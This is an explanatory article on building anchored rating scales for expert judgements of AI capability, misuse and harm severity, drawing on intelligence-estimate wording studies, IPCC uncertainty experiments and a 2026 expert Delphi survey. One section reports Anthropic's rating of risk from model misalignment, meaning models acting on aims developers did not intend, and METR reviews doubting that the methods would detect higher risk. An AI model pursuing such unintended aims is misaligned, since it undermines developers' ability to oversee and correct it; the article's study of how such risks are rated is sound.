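# Anchored rating scales for expert judgements of AI capability, misuse potential and harm severity

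## Why vague risk words need anchors

An anchored rating scale is an ordered set of answers, each with an explicit description, number or example. Governments, companies and research groups use such scales when they ask experts how capable an AI system is, how easily someone could misuse it, or how much harm would follow. Without anchors, experts tend to answer in words like "high" and "severe". If two experts both call the financial damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack severe, one may be thinking of a $10 million loss, enough to ruin a mid-sized firm, and the other of a $10 billion loss. They would give the same answer even though their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

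An anchored scale would have shown that the two experts disagreed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The scale defines a loss between $1 million and $100 million as "substantial" and one between $100 million and $10 billion as "severe". The expert with $10 million in mind would have had to choose "substantial", the lower of the two ratings.

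### The parts of a scale

The single quality that experts judge is the dimension, here financial loss. A question about "how bad" an attack would be mixes several dimensions, because money, deaths and damage to public institutions can all make an event bad and two people may weigh them differently. A level is one step of the scale, such as "4, severe". The anchor is the description, number or example that fixes what the level means. (Psychologists also speak of "anchoring bias", the pull that a number seen beforehand exerts on a later estimate. That is a different thing.)

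Most severity scales are ordinal, meaning that their levels are ranked but the distances between them are unknown. In the dollar ranges that Saeri and colleagues used, level 3 spans $99 million and level 4 spans $9.9 billion, so moving up one level does not always add the same amount of harm.

Ratings can have high agreement and high stability but poor validity. Agreement is how often different raters give the same item the same level. Stability is how often an item gets the same level when people rate it again later. Validity is how well the rating tracks what it is supposed to measure. The two experts above agree perfectly, and could keep agreeing every month for a year, yet at least one of them is badly wrong about the loss. A panel that reports only agreement and stability has therefore not shown that its ratings are right.

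### Four ways to ask the same question

A panel that wants financial loss rated on a five-level scale must decide what raters will see beside each level. The table shows level 4. The numeric range comes from Saeri and colleagues, and the described example is invented.

| Format | What the rater sees at level 4 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bare numbers | "4", on a scale where 5 is worst | Where 4 begins, and whether 5 means the worst loss imaginable or the worst one likely |
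| Words only | "4, severe" | How large a loss has to be before it is severe |
| Numeric ranges | "4, a loss of $100 million to $10 billion" | Which losses count, whose they are, and over what period |
| Described examples | "4, an attack that shuts a country's main payment system for a week" | How to place an attack that looks nothing like the example |

The table does not rank the types of anchor, because each suits different harms. A numeric range only works where the dimension has a natural unit, and many of the harms that worry AI experts have none. Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophic physical harm as more than a million deaths, but for political harm they had to use a description, "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". They concede that anchors on the same level may not be equally bad, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong on the same level as a far higher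 death toll. Described examples can cover harms without a natural unit, but each rater then has to judge how closely a case resembles the example.

The panel also has to do more work to write ranges and descriptions, and raters have to do more work to read them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how differently people interpret plain words.

### How differently people read risk words

The best evidence concerns words for probability. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate which concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official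 was surprised because he had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. Although they had worked on the text together and approved the same sentence, the lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

Kent and a colleague responded by building what was in effect an anchored scale. Their first attempt began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, an order Kent later considered backwards. The second began with the odds and had only five steps: "almost certain" stood for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%, each with a margin of between 5 and 12 points. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, resisted the scheme. They thought that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision, and they wanted to keep phrases like "may well" for their flavour.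 Kent regretfully accepted one of their arguments, that many readers are poets too and will pass over a careful definition without noticing it. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and spent years pressing the case with colleagues one at a time.

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a later survey by Wark, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers assigned a percentage to each of 41 expressions. Wark counted an expression as having a consensus if at least 70% of respondents came within ten points of the most common answer. Sixteen of the 41 passed. "Probably" passed easily, with 90% of the analysts close to 75%, while "serious possibility" and "possibly" failed, with 49% and 53% agreement. The policy officers, who read intelligence reports, consistently assigned lower probabilities than the analysts who write them.

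Some words carry a shared meaning on their own, but severity is a matter of size, and Wark's respondents had more trouble with words of size than with words of likelihood. When given "considerable" with no sentence around it, 47% declined to attach a number, as did 34% for "significant". The most common range chosen for "many" was 10 to 1,000. Wark's survey was informal and tested only nine expressions of size, so this evidence is thin, but it is the part of the survey most relevant to a word like "severe".

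The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives its authors a table of probability words. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, ran controlled experiments to test whether readers interpret the words this way. They recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences from the 2007 report, four of them reworded to balance the terms. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant.

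There were four groups of volunteers. A control group saw only the sentences. A second group could also click a button at any time to see the IPCC's table. The third group saw the IPCC's numeric range printed beside the word in every sentence, and the fourth saw a narrower range that fell inside the IPCC's.

When the text gave no numerical ranges, 53% of best estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions. The errors tended toward the middle of the scale, so readers took strong statements as weaker than intended. A quarter of the subjects read "very likely" as less than 70%, and the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Access to the table of definitions helped only a little. Across the four main terms, the share of subjects whose whole range fitted the definitions was 6% in the control group and 13.5% in the group that could open the table with a button.

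Printing the range beside the word helped more. The share of best estimates outside the definitions fell from 53% to 41%, and respondents distinguished between the two negative terms, with median estimates of 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely". The gain was limited because about two in five estimates still contradicted the definition on the screen or a narrower version of it.

The same pattern appears beyond volunteers from a single American university. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger test, published in 2014 with Por, Broomell and Smithson, which gathered almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Each participant read eight IPCC sentences, either with the translation table supplied separately or with the range printed beside the word. In every sample, people read the statements as closer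 to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range in the sentence raised the share of estimates that matched the definition from about 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from about 38% to 48% for "likely". It also brought the estimates of speakers of different languages closer together, which matters for any international panel.

Part of the remaining mismatch comes from the definitions themselves. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built alternative word lists from the meanings people already give the terms, and readers understood these better than the official lists. Budescu reports one comparison in which the researchers set cut-off points from American answers and tested them on Australian and British readers. About 40% of readings matched the new definitions, against 26% for the IPCC's. Most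 people do not reserve "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. When an anchor is far from a word's ordinary meaning, readers' usual sense of the word works against it, and a panel may do better to choose a different label. According to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, the IPCC amended its guidelines, partly in response to the 2009 experiment. In 2016 Budescu was still urging it to print a range every time it used one of the words.

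Most of these readers were lay people interpreting other people's sentences, whereas panel members are specialists choosing a level themselves. Expertise may narrow the spread of interpretations, although it did little to narrow it among the members of Kent's board.

### A current case: "low" risk at Anthropic

AI companies now publish risk ratings in similarly vague words. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, and the concern is that this could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low" in February, and it noted in August that the evidence could still plausibly support that rating.

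The report has a section of definitions for this type of risk, but it states its main claims in words, with no probability or range beside them. It rates expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and calls severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely". Four claims support that second rating, two worded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger word than any one of them does alone, so the step may well be sound. But a reader can't check it without knowing how much probability each word stands for and how far the pieces of evidence overlap. A reader who has to look up definitions elsewhere in a long document is in roughly the same position as the volunteers with the button.

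Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the rating in October for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

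The company and the reviewers thus endorse the same word, but their estimates may differ. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at one in ten thousand could both call it "low". Similarly, unless the boundary between "very low" and "low" is fixed, an outsider cannot tell whether the move up reflects a higher risk or a change in the boundary.

METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but they also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The stated threshold gave them something definite to dispute, which the word "low" had not.

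### Disagreement of belief and disagreement of meaning

Two raters can give different answers because they believe different things about the world or because they use the same word differently. A rater who expects a loss of *x* will answer "severe" if *x* is at least *t*, the smallest loss that rater would call severe. If one rater answers "severe" and another does not, a reader cannot tell from the answers alone whether the raters differ in the loss they expect, in their definition of "severe", or in both.

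Take the two experts from the beginning and add a third.

| Rater | Expected loss (*x*) | Calls a loss severe from (*t*) | Answer in plain words | Answer once *t* is $100 million for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | $5 million | Severe | Substantial |
| B | $10 billion | $1 billion | Severe | Severe |
| C | $10 million | $100 million | Substantial | Substantial |

A and C expect exactly the same loss, and B expects one a thousand times larger, but when they use words without an anchor, A and B seem to agree and A and C seem to differ. The anchor gives all three the same threshold, *t*, so their answers then differ only where their beliefs fall on different sides of it. It does not change those beliefs, *x*, so it can remove only disagreement about meaning.

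A good anchor may therefore lower agreement. It brings A's and C's ratings closer together but moves A's and B's further apart, and experiments would have to show which effect is larger in a real panel. Kent's board was in the position of A and B. Its members put the odds anywhere from 20% to 80%, and a vague phrase let them all sign the estimate. A numbered scale would have exposed their disagreement before the estimate went out.

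In the climate experiments, Budescu and colleagues asked subjects what the report's writers meant rather than what they themselves believed about the climate, so the answers differed largely because subjects understood the words differently. Each person read a word fairly consistently from sentence to sentence, but readings varied widely between people, and these differences showed no consistent link with attitudes to climate change.

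Saeri and colleagues similarly distinguish genuine disagreement from "artificial" disagreement, though their artificial category includes disagreement caused by hasty reasoning as well as by misunderstood definitions. Their remedy is the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. These rounds can change what experts believe as well as how they read the scale, whereas an anchor affects only how they read it.

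Raters may also interpret the item being rated differently, and anchoring the levels of the scale does not prevent this. Budescu and colleagues cite an IPCC statement that a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation is very unlikely. Readers who share a definition of "very unlikely" may still picture different events, because the statement doesn't specify how large or how abrupt the transition would be. A panel asked to rate "a major AI-enabled cyberattack" has the same problem, and needs to agree on what counts as major before its members can usefully argue about how much damage the attack would do.

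## How a panel builds its scale before rating

Most of the work on an anchored scale comes before the first rating. The people who build the scale decide what raters will judge, write anchors from real cases and test the anchors on people who did not write them. They then keep the wording fixed while the panel rates, compares reasons and rates again. Psychologists developed much of this procedure in the 1960s and 1970s to rate job performance, and AI risk researchers have adopted parts of it.

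### Fixing what the panel will rate

A panel can sharpen an item like "a major AI-enabled cyberattack" by narrowing it to a single scenario, as Murray, Papadatos and colleagues did in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, then installs malware on its systems and steals data or money. The researchers divided the scenario into six steps and asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the group's chance of success at only one, making and deploying the malware. They told the experts to assume that the phishing had already worked and that the criminals could use the language model's full capabilities, so that no expert had to guess about either condition.

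Builders also need to tell raters what to compare the harm with. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, one expert complained that this was unclear for the risk of AI that works less well for some groups than for others. The expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain patients, who then miss out on transplants. The expert supposed that this caused dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. It was unclear whether a rater should count all of them or only those beyond what would happen with the most likely alternative, a costly blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover. The two counts could easily fall on different levels, since the scale puts 1 to 99 casualties at level 3 and larger numbers higher.

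The time horizon and the background scenario need the same care. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because they thought that a shorter period would tie experts too closely to current capabilities, and that 10 or 15 years would add uncertainty without making the findings more useful. They asked about two futures, one in which organisations carry on as before and one with "pragmatic mitigations". They kept the description of the second brief because a detailed list of policies would have built in assumptions that experts might reject. They still included a description because, without one, some experts would have pictured the best case and others the worst.

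The builders then split the object being rated into dimensions. Saeri and colleagues described each severity level in ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but they collected a single overall judgement for each risk in each scenario. An expert who covered all 24 risks therefore made 48 severity judgements, instead of the 480 needed to rate each area separately. The researchers acknowledge that, with a single overall judgement, experts may have focused on one kind of harm and given less weight to the others.

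Separate ratings are only useful if raters can keep the dimensions apart. Finley (1975), in *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity*, describes the "halo effect", in which a rater's general impression of a person influences the ratings of different qualities. An expert who thinks a model is dangerous might similarly rate it high on every dimension, and ten ratings would then contain little more information than one.

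### Collecting cases and writing anchors

The psychologists Patricia Smith and L. M. Kendall introduced the best-known method for writing anchors in 1963. It produces a behaviourally anchored rating scale, on which the levels carry examples of things people do at work. A safety scale, for instance, might run from a supervisor who ignores hazards to one who takes active steps to reduce them. Finley explains that Smith and Kendall had people in the organisation, rather than the researcher, define the dimensions and anchors.

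Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues (1994) documented this process in unusual detail for the US Army in *The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors*. They ran seven workshops for 93 supervisors and taught them to write up incidents they had seen, covering what the supervisor did, what led up to it and what followed. The instructors handed out three badly written incidents and showed how to correct them. The participants wrote for about two and a half hours per workshop and produced 841 incidents in total. Three psychologists then sorted incidents independently, compared results, revised the categories and repeated the exercise on new batches until they had 12 dimensions. They kept 600 incidents after discarding those that were illegible, fragmentary, near-duplicates or a mix of several kinds of behaviour.

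An AI panel can base the lower levels of its scale on incident reports and published tests of models. There has been no AI catastrophe to describe at the top, so the highest anchors have to come from other disasters or from imagination. Many panels will prefer to adapt existing anchors, as Saeri and colleagues did with a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and a severity scale by the researcher Simon Mylius. This saves months, but anchors may be less useful outside the setting they were written for. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974), supervisors at two large hospitals rated nurses on a borrowed scale of the Smith and Kendall type, which had only a slight advantage over simple numbers in raters' agreement and confidence.

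Vivid examples can bias ratings. *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* reports an experiment in which 180 people watched recorded lectures and rated them on scales whose anchors described good or bad moments that occurred in the recordings but were not typical of the lecturer. The ratings moved towards those anchors. It made no difference whether people read the scale before or after watching, which suggests that the anchors distorted what raters remembered and not what they noticed. A panel that will rate ransomware attacks on hospitals should therefore be cautious about using one famous hospital attack as an anchor, because raters may recognise the resemblance and not assess the case any further.

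### Choosing the format

More levels allow finer distinctions, but each one needs its own anchor and adds a boundary for raters to argue over. Saeri and colleagues chose five. Their pilot led them to raise a financial threshold, which left a gap between two levels, but they decided against adding a sixth because they thought the extra reading would outweigh the gain in precision. A sensible upper limit is the number of levels that people can reliably tell apart, which the builders can test.

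The numbers printed on a scale can also change how people understand the words beside them, as *Rating Scales: Numeric Values May Change the Meaning of Scale Labels* (1991) warns. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters* reports that the labels employers commonly used were more negative than the people who wrote them believed, so raters moved towards the top of the scale to avoid them.

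An item can fit no level if the scale has gaps, or two if its levels overlap. Overlaps between numbers are easy to fix. On the scale used by Saeri and colleagues, a loss of exactly $100 million fits both level 3 and level 4, and the wording "at least $100 million" would fix this. Overlaps between descriptions are harder to fix. For human and civil rights, level 2 covers "significant to severe restrictions" and level 3 covers "major to widespread rights violations", and both affect thousands of people. Raters have to decide whether "severe" is worse than "major", although anchors are meant to spare them that decision.

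A "don't know" option lets raters who know little about an item say so instead of guessing. Such raters tend to avoid extreme ratings, as Finley notes, so their guesses look exactly like informed judgements of moderate harm. Saeri and colleagues offered "don't know" on their scales for vulnerability and responsibility, and on most questions they had experts rate only the risks they knew about. This made the panel uneven, with 163 experts for AI's lack of transparency and 34 for environmental harm. It may also have made the panel more worried, because specialists can be especially concerned about the risks in their own field.

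The builders must also decide whether each rater picks one level or spreads probability over several. On an ordinary scale, someone who expects minor harm but sees a 10% chance of catastrophe would have to answer "minor", and the 10% would not be recorded. Saeri and colleagues gave each expert 100 percentage points to distribute across the five levels. This mattered because the experts' average severity scores clustered around "substantial" while their views on the chance of catastrophe diverged sharply.

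The mixed standard scale of Blanz and Ghiselli (1972), which Finley tested, hides the scale from raters. They see a high, a middle and a low description of the same quality, scattered among descriptions of other qualities, and mark each employee as better than, equal to or worse than each description. Three descriptions with three possible marks allow 27 combinations, of which only seven are consistent. Marking an employee as better than the high description but worse than the low one, for example, is an inconsistency that an ordinary scale would not reveal. AI panels could use this format in a pilot to find anchors that raters do not place in the intended order.

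### Retranslation: testing anchors on fresh judges

Someone who wrote an anchor for level 4 will naturally read it as level 4. Smith and Kendall's remedy, "retranslation", resembles checking a translation by having someone else translate it back into the original language. The builders remove the labels from the anchors, shuffle the anchors and give them to judges who did not help write them. The judges decide which dimension each anchor belongs to and how high it falls on that dimension. If they do not place an anchor where its writer intended, the builders rewrite it or drop it.

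Suppose that ten judges place two invented anchors on a scale from 1 to 5, and that the author meant both for level 4.

| Candidate anchor | The ten placements | Mean | Standard deviation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An attack shuts a country's main payment system for a week" | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0.45 | Keep |
| "An attack seriously disrupts an important public service" | 2, 5, 3, 4, 5, 2, 4, 3, 5, 3 | 3.6 | 1.11 | Rewrite |

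The standard deviation measures how far the placements typically lie from their mean. Eight judges placed the payment anchor at its mean and two placed it one level away, so the squared differences add up to 2. Dividing by ten and taking the square root gives 0.45. Only two of the ten judges placed the public-service anchor at level 4, and the rest ranged from 2 to 5, but the mean rounds to 4, so a builder who looked only at means might keep it. The judges presumably had different services in mind and different ideas of what "seriously" means. A better version might read "an attack shuts emergency call centres in three cities for two days". It would need new judges, since the first ten have already seen the original.

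The mean shows where an anchor belongs on the scale. If all ten judges had put the payment anchor at level 3, it would be clear but in the wrong place, and the builders could move it there.

Sadacca and colleagues gave their 600 incidents to 66 new supervisors, and at least 16 judged each one. They kept an incident if at least half of its judges put it in the same dimension, which left 421. They then dropped any whose ratings on a nine-point effectiveness scale had a standard deviation above 1.333, which left 325. A nine-point scale has eight steps and a five-point scale has four, so the equivalent cut-off for the example above would be about 0.67.

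The incidents that passed both tests did not evenly represent supervisors' work. Judges agreed well about health and safety, where 26 of 32 incidents passed, but poorly about resolving conflicts between employees, where only 9 of 28 did. Participants also named conflict resolution as one of the hardest dimensions to rate. An AI panel should expect a similar pattern, with plenty of usable anchors for deaths and power cuts and few for damage to democracy or trust. If the panel keeps only the anchors that pass, its scale could be precise about physical harm but have too few anchors to rate other harms well.

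Almost no incidents of middling performance survived for the Army scales either. They made up fewer than 3% of the 325 incidents, so the researchers had to write most of the middle anchors themselves, as halfway points between the good and bad ones. Brown, Sinclair and Hauenstein (2010), in *BARS and Those Mysterious, Missing Middle Anchors*, trace part of this common problem to the standard-deviation test itself. People may also remember fewer unremarkable events.

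Judges can place a level 3 anchor too high or too low, but they can only place a level 5 anchor too low, because the scale ends there. If a third of judges read a level 3 anchor one level too low, a third read it correctly and a third read it one level too high, their placements are 2, 3 and 4, with a standard deviation of 0.82. If they are equally unsure about a level 5 anchor, the judges who would go higher have to choose 5, so the placements are 4, 5 and 5, with a standard deviation of 0.47. A panel that uses a standard deviation of 0.67 as its cut-off would keep the level 5 anchor and reject the level 3 one, although the judges were equally unsure about both.

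Brown and colleagues propose a different index of agreement, which compares the spread of the ratings with the widest spread possible at the same mean. For a scale from *L* to *H*, with mean rating *M* and standard deviation *s*, the index is 1 − 2*s*² / [(*H* − *M*)(*M* − *L*)]. Perfect agreement scores 1. The middle and top anchors in the example score 0.67 and 0.64, so neither has an unfair advantage. The payment anchor scores 0.87 and the public-service anchor 0.32, so the decisions in the table do not change.

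Builders should calculate agreement separately for each anchor, whichever index they use. *Development and Validation of a Workplace Age-Friendliness Measure* reports an overall coefficient of agreement of only 0.19, where 1 would be perfect, even though agreement was strong on items specific to older workers, such as retirement planning. Agreement was weak on general items, such as flexible employment.

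Builders may also remove judges who often disagree with the majority. Sadacca and colleagues dropped two of their 66 judges, who had sided with the majority on 53% and 56% of incidents when the average was 84%. Those two may well have been careless, but on a contested subject like AI, such judges may belong to a minority school of thought, and removing them would make the anchors look clearer than they are.

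### Thinking aloud and practice ratings

Retranslation shows whether judges disagree about an anchor, but not why. To find out why, builders can ask a few people to think aloud while completing the whole survey. Saeri and colleagues did this with six experts from AI research, policy and industry. The exercise prompted the change to the financial threshold and showed that testers understood "pragmatic mitigations" as realistic near-term measures, as the researchers had intended. Testers also found it artificial to rank risks beyond the first few, so the final survey asked experts to pick up to three top concerns without ranking them.

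Six testers will catch common misreadings but can easily miss rarer ones. If one rater in ten would misread a question, the chance that at least one of six randomly chosen testers misreads it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

Practice ratings give the builders another chance to improve the scale. The raters score trial items alone, then meet to find out why their scores differed. In *Adaptation and validation of two annotation scales for assessing social skills*, four specialists in human behaviour scored 18 trial videos. The researchers measured how well the raters agreed, and the raters then met to discuss whether they could understand and use the scales. Trial items should resemble the real ones but not be among them, because otherwise the panel will have agreed on answers before the real rating begins.

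Murray and colleagues began their workshop with a warm-up discussion, and seven experts answered all the questions. The researchers excluded two experts' responses because conversations after the workshop confirmed that both had misinterpreted the question. That is a serious loss in such a small group, and a practice round with a few minutes of explanation might have prevented it.

After practice, the builders freeze the scale's text. If they changed an anchor between rounds, nobody could tell whether a rating changed because the expert had reconsidered or because the scale was different. They also need a rule for cases that no anchor fits, and *Integrating behavioral assessment in instructional design for competency-based medical education* recommends that subject specialists and assessment specialists write such guidance together. The frozen text should also define consensus. For vulnerability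 and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median, the middle rating. They also required a minimum share to fall exactly on the median, but their methods section gives that share as more than 60% and their supplement as more than 50%, so it is unclear whether an item with 55% on the median meets this requirement.

### Rating alone, comparing reasons, rating again

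Under the Delphi method, the panel applies the frozen scale in several anonymous rounds. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, a month apart, in late 2025. Between rounds, experts saw charts of the panel's answers, individual comments, and summaries of those comments. The survey automatically filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave a rating unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

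Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor or a forceful speaker to sway the group, but raters are still drawn towards the majority because they can see where most of the others stand. Suppose five raters choose 2, 3, 3, 3 and 5. After seeing the chart, the two outliers each move one step inwards, so the second-round ratings are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The standard deviation falls from 0.98 to 0.40, while the mean stays at 3.2. The panel looks far more certain even though it has learned nothing, and it has lost information if the rater who chose 5 knew something the others did not.

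Organisers can ask everyone who changes a rating to say why. A reply such as "I had not considered that hospitals share a supplier" suggests that the rater learned something. There is more reason to suspect conformity when a rater moves to the median without comment.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) lets the experts talk to each other. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, explain that it grew out of Australian government work on biosecurity and that researchers later tested it in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency. They recommend a varied group of about 10 to 20 people, and at least two outside specialists to check the draft questions. Practice questions can be about the weather or share prices, where the answers soon become known.

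In the first stage, the experts research the questions and make private estimates without speaking to one another. For a probability, each gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. This order makes people consider the extremes before they become attached to a single figure. For a quantity, they also state how confident they are that the truth lies within their range, and the analyst widens or narrows the ranges so that they all have the same level of confidence. For example, a range of 10 to 40 around a best guess of 20, given with 60% confidence, becomes about 7 to 47 at 80%.

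The experts then see all the estimates under code names and discuss them. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true figure so high or so low. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and Hemming and colleagues stress that the group need not reach consensus. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the second estimates. Researchers still dispute whether simple averaging is the best way to combine estimates of quantities, and averaging levels on an ordinal scale raises further difficulties.

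Hemming and colleagues give an example in which discussion improved a group's estimate. The group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts gave figures of 0.50 or less, but the exception was so large that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. On a chart this would look much like the five raters above, with an outlier giving way to the majority. But the starfish estimates could be checked against the true figure. A panel on AI risk cannot yet check its ratings of the harm that AI will do by 2030, so it has to judge from the reasons people gave whether its agreement came from evidence or conformity.

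Open discussion also brings back some of the social pressure that Delphi keeps out. Murray and colleagues, who used IDEA, put people from the same organisation into different groups, partly so that each group would include people from both public and private employers. For each question, experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise. Five minutes is long enough to discover that a colleague understood a term differently, but hardly enough to work through a disagreement about how criminals write malware.

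Even raters who agree honestly can have too little evidence. Finley cites a 1959 study of submarine sailors in which aptitude tests and training results predicted supervisors' ratings better when the supervisors disagreed than when they agreed. One explanation is that the supervisors who disagreed had seen different sides of a sailor's work, so together they knew more.

### Who chooses the anchors

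The choice of anchors can change a panel's results even when the raters' beliefs stay the same. An early manual, *Procedures in employment psychology*, advises making the second and fourth of five phrases closer in meaning to the middle one than to the extremes, because this spreads the ratings out. The opposite spacing would bunch the ratings together, and the same raters would appear to see little difference between the people they were judging. Saeri and colleagues report that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, but warn that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across that threshold.

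Leaving a type of harm out of the scale has a stronger effect. AI welfare was one of the 24 risks, but none of the ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems. The instructions told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, and many found this difficult. AI welfare received low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues caution against taking these as a judgement that it is unimportant.

Smith and Kendall had future raters build the scale, so that it would use vocabulary they already shared and they would have a reason to take it seriously. But colleagues also share blind spots. In the Army project, supervisors wrote all the incidents and other supervisors judged them, so the employees they supervised had no say in what counted as good supervision.

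Hemming and colleagues reserve structured elicitation for scientific questions and exclude value judgements, but a severity scale contains both. How many people an attack would kill is a question of fact that experts can help answer. The scale that Saeri and colleagues used also places "systematic voter suppression" on the same level as 1 to 99 casualties, and knowledge of machine learning does not qualify anyone to decide whether that is right. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on the anchors. Their panel judged AI users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, which is a good reason to include those groups in setting the levels.

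## Scales for the severity of harm

Saeri and colleagues published their full severity scale, the panel's ratings and dozens of comments explaining the experts' answers, so outsiders can see how a large panel applied one scale to very different AI risks. The scale derives from one for rating single incidents, one kind of harm at a time. The panel used it to forecast five years of harm of every kind at once, and this mismatch caused many of the panel's difficulties.

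### The panel and its question

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the study with the University of Queensland from September to November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine worked at leading AI companies. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do.

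The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. On its results site, MIT FutureTech gives the severity question as "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from this risk between 2025 and 2030. Experts spread their 100 points over the levels twice, once assuming "business as usual", with no new safeguards specific to AI, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations".

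The table shows five of the scale's ten kinds of harm, with the wording shortened.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption at most | Slight irregularities at most | Contained leak of basic data at most |
| 2, Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Power cut across a city | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
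| 3, Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4, Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5, Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Several countries without power | Worldwide collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state |

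The other five columns cover property damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, and human and civil rights.

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it at the highest level that any of those harms reached. A cyberattack that kills nobody, cuts power to one city and costs $2 billion is "severe" because of its financial cost alone. This rule let experts give one answer instead of ten, but it also made the top level easier to reach. If a risk has a 1% chance of reaching level 5 in each of the ten columns, and the columns are independent, the chance that it reaches level 5 in at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Real harms tend to occur together, so the true effect would be smaller, but a scale with more columns will still tend to produce more catastrophic ratings. The rule also gives the most influence to the column with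 the lowest thresholds.

### What the panel found

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Catastrophe under business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
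| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

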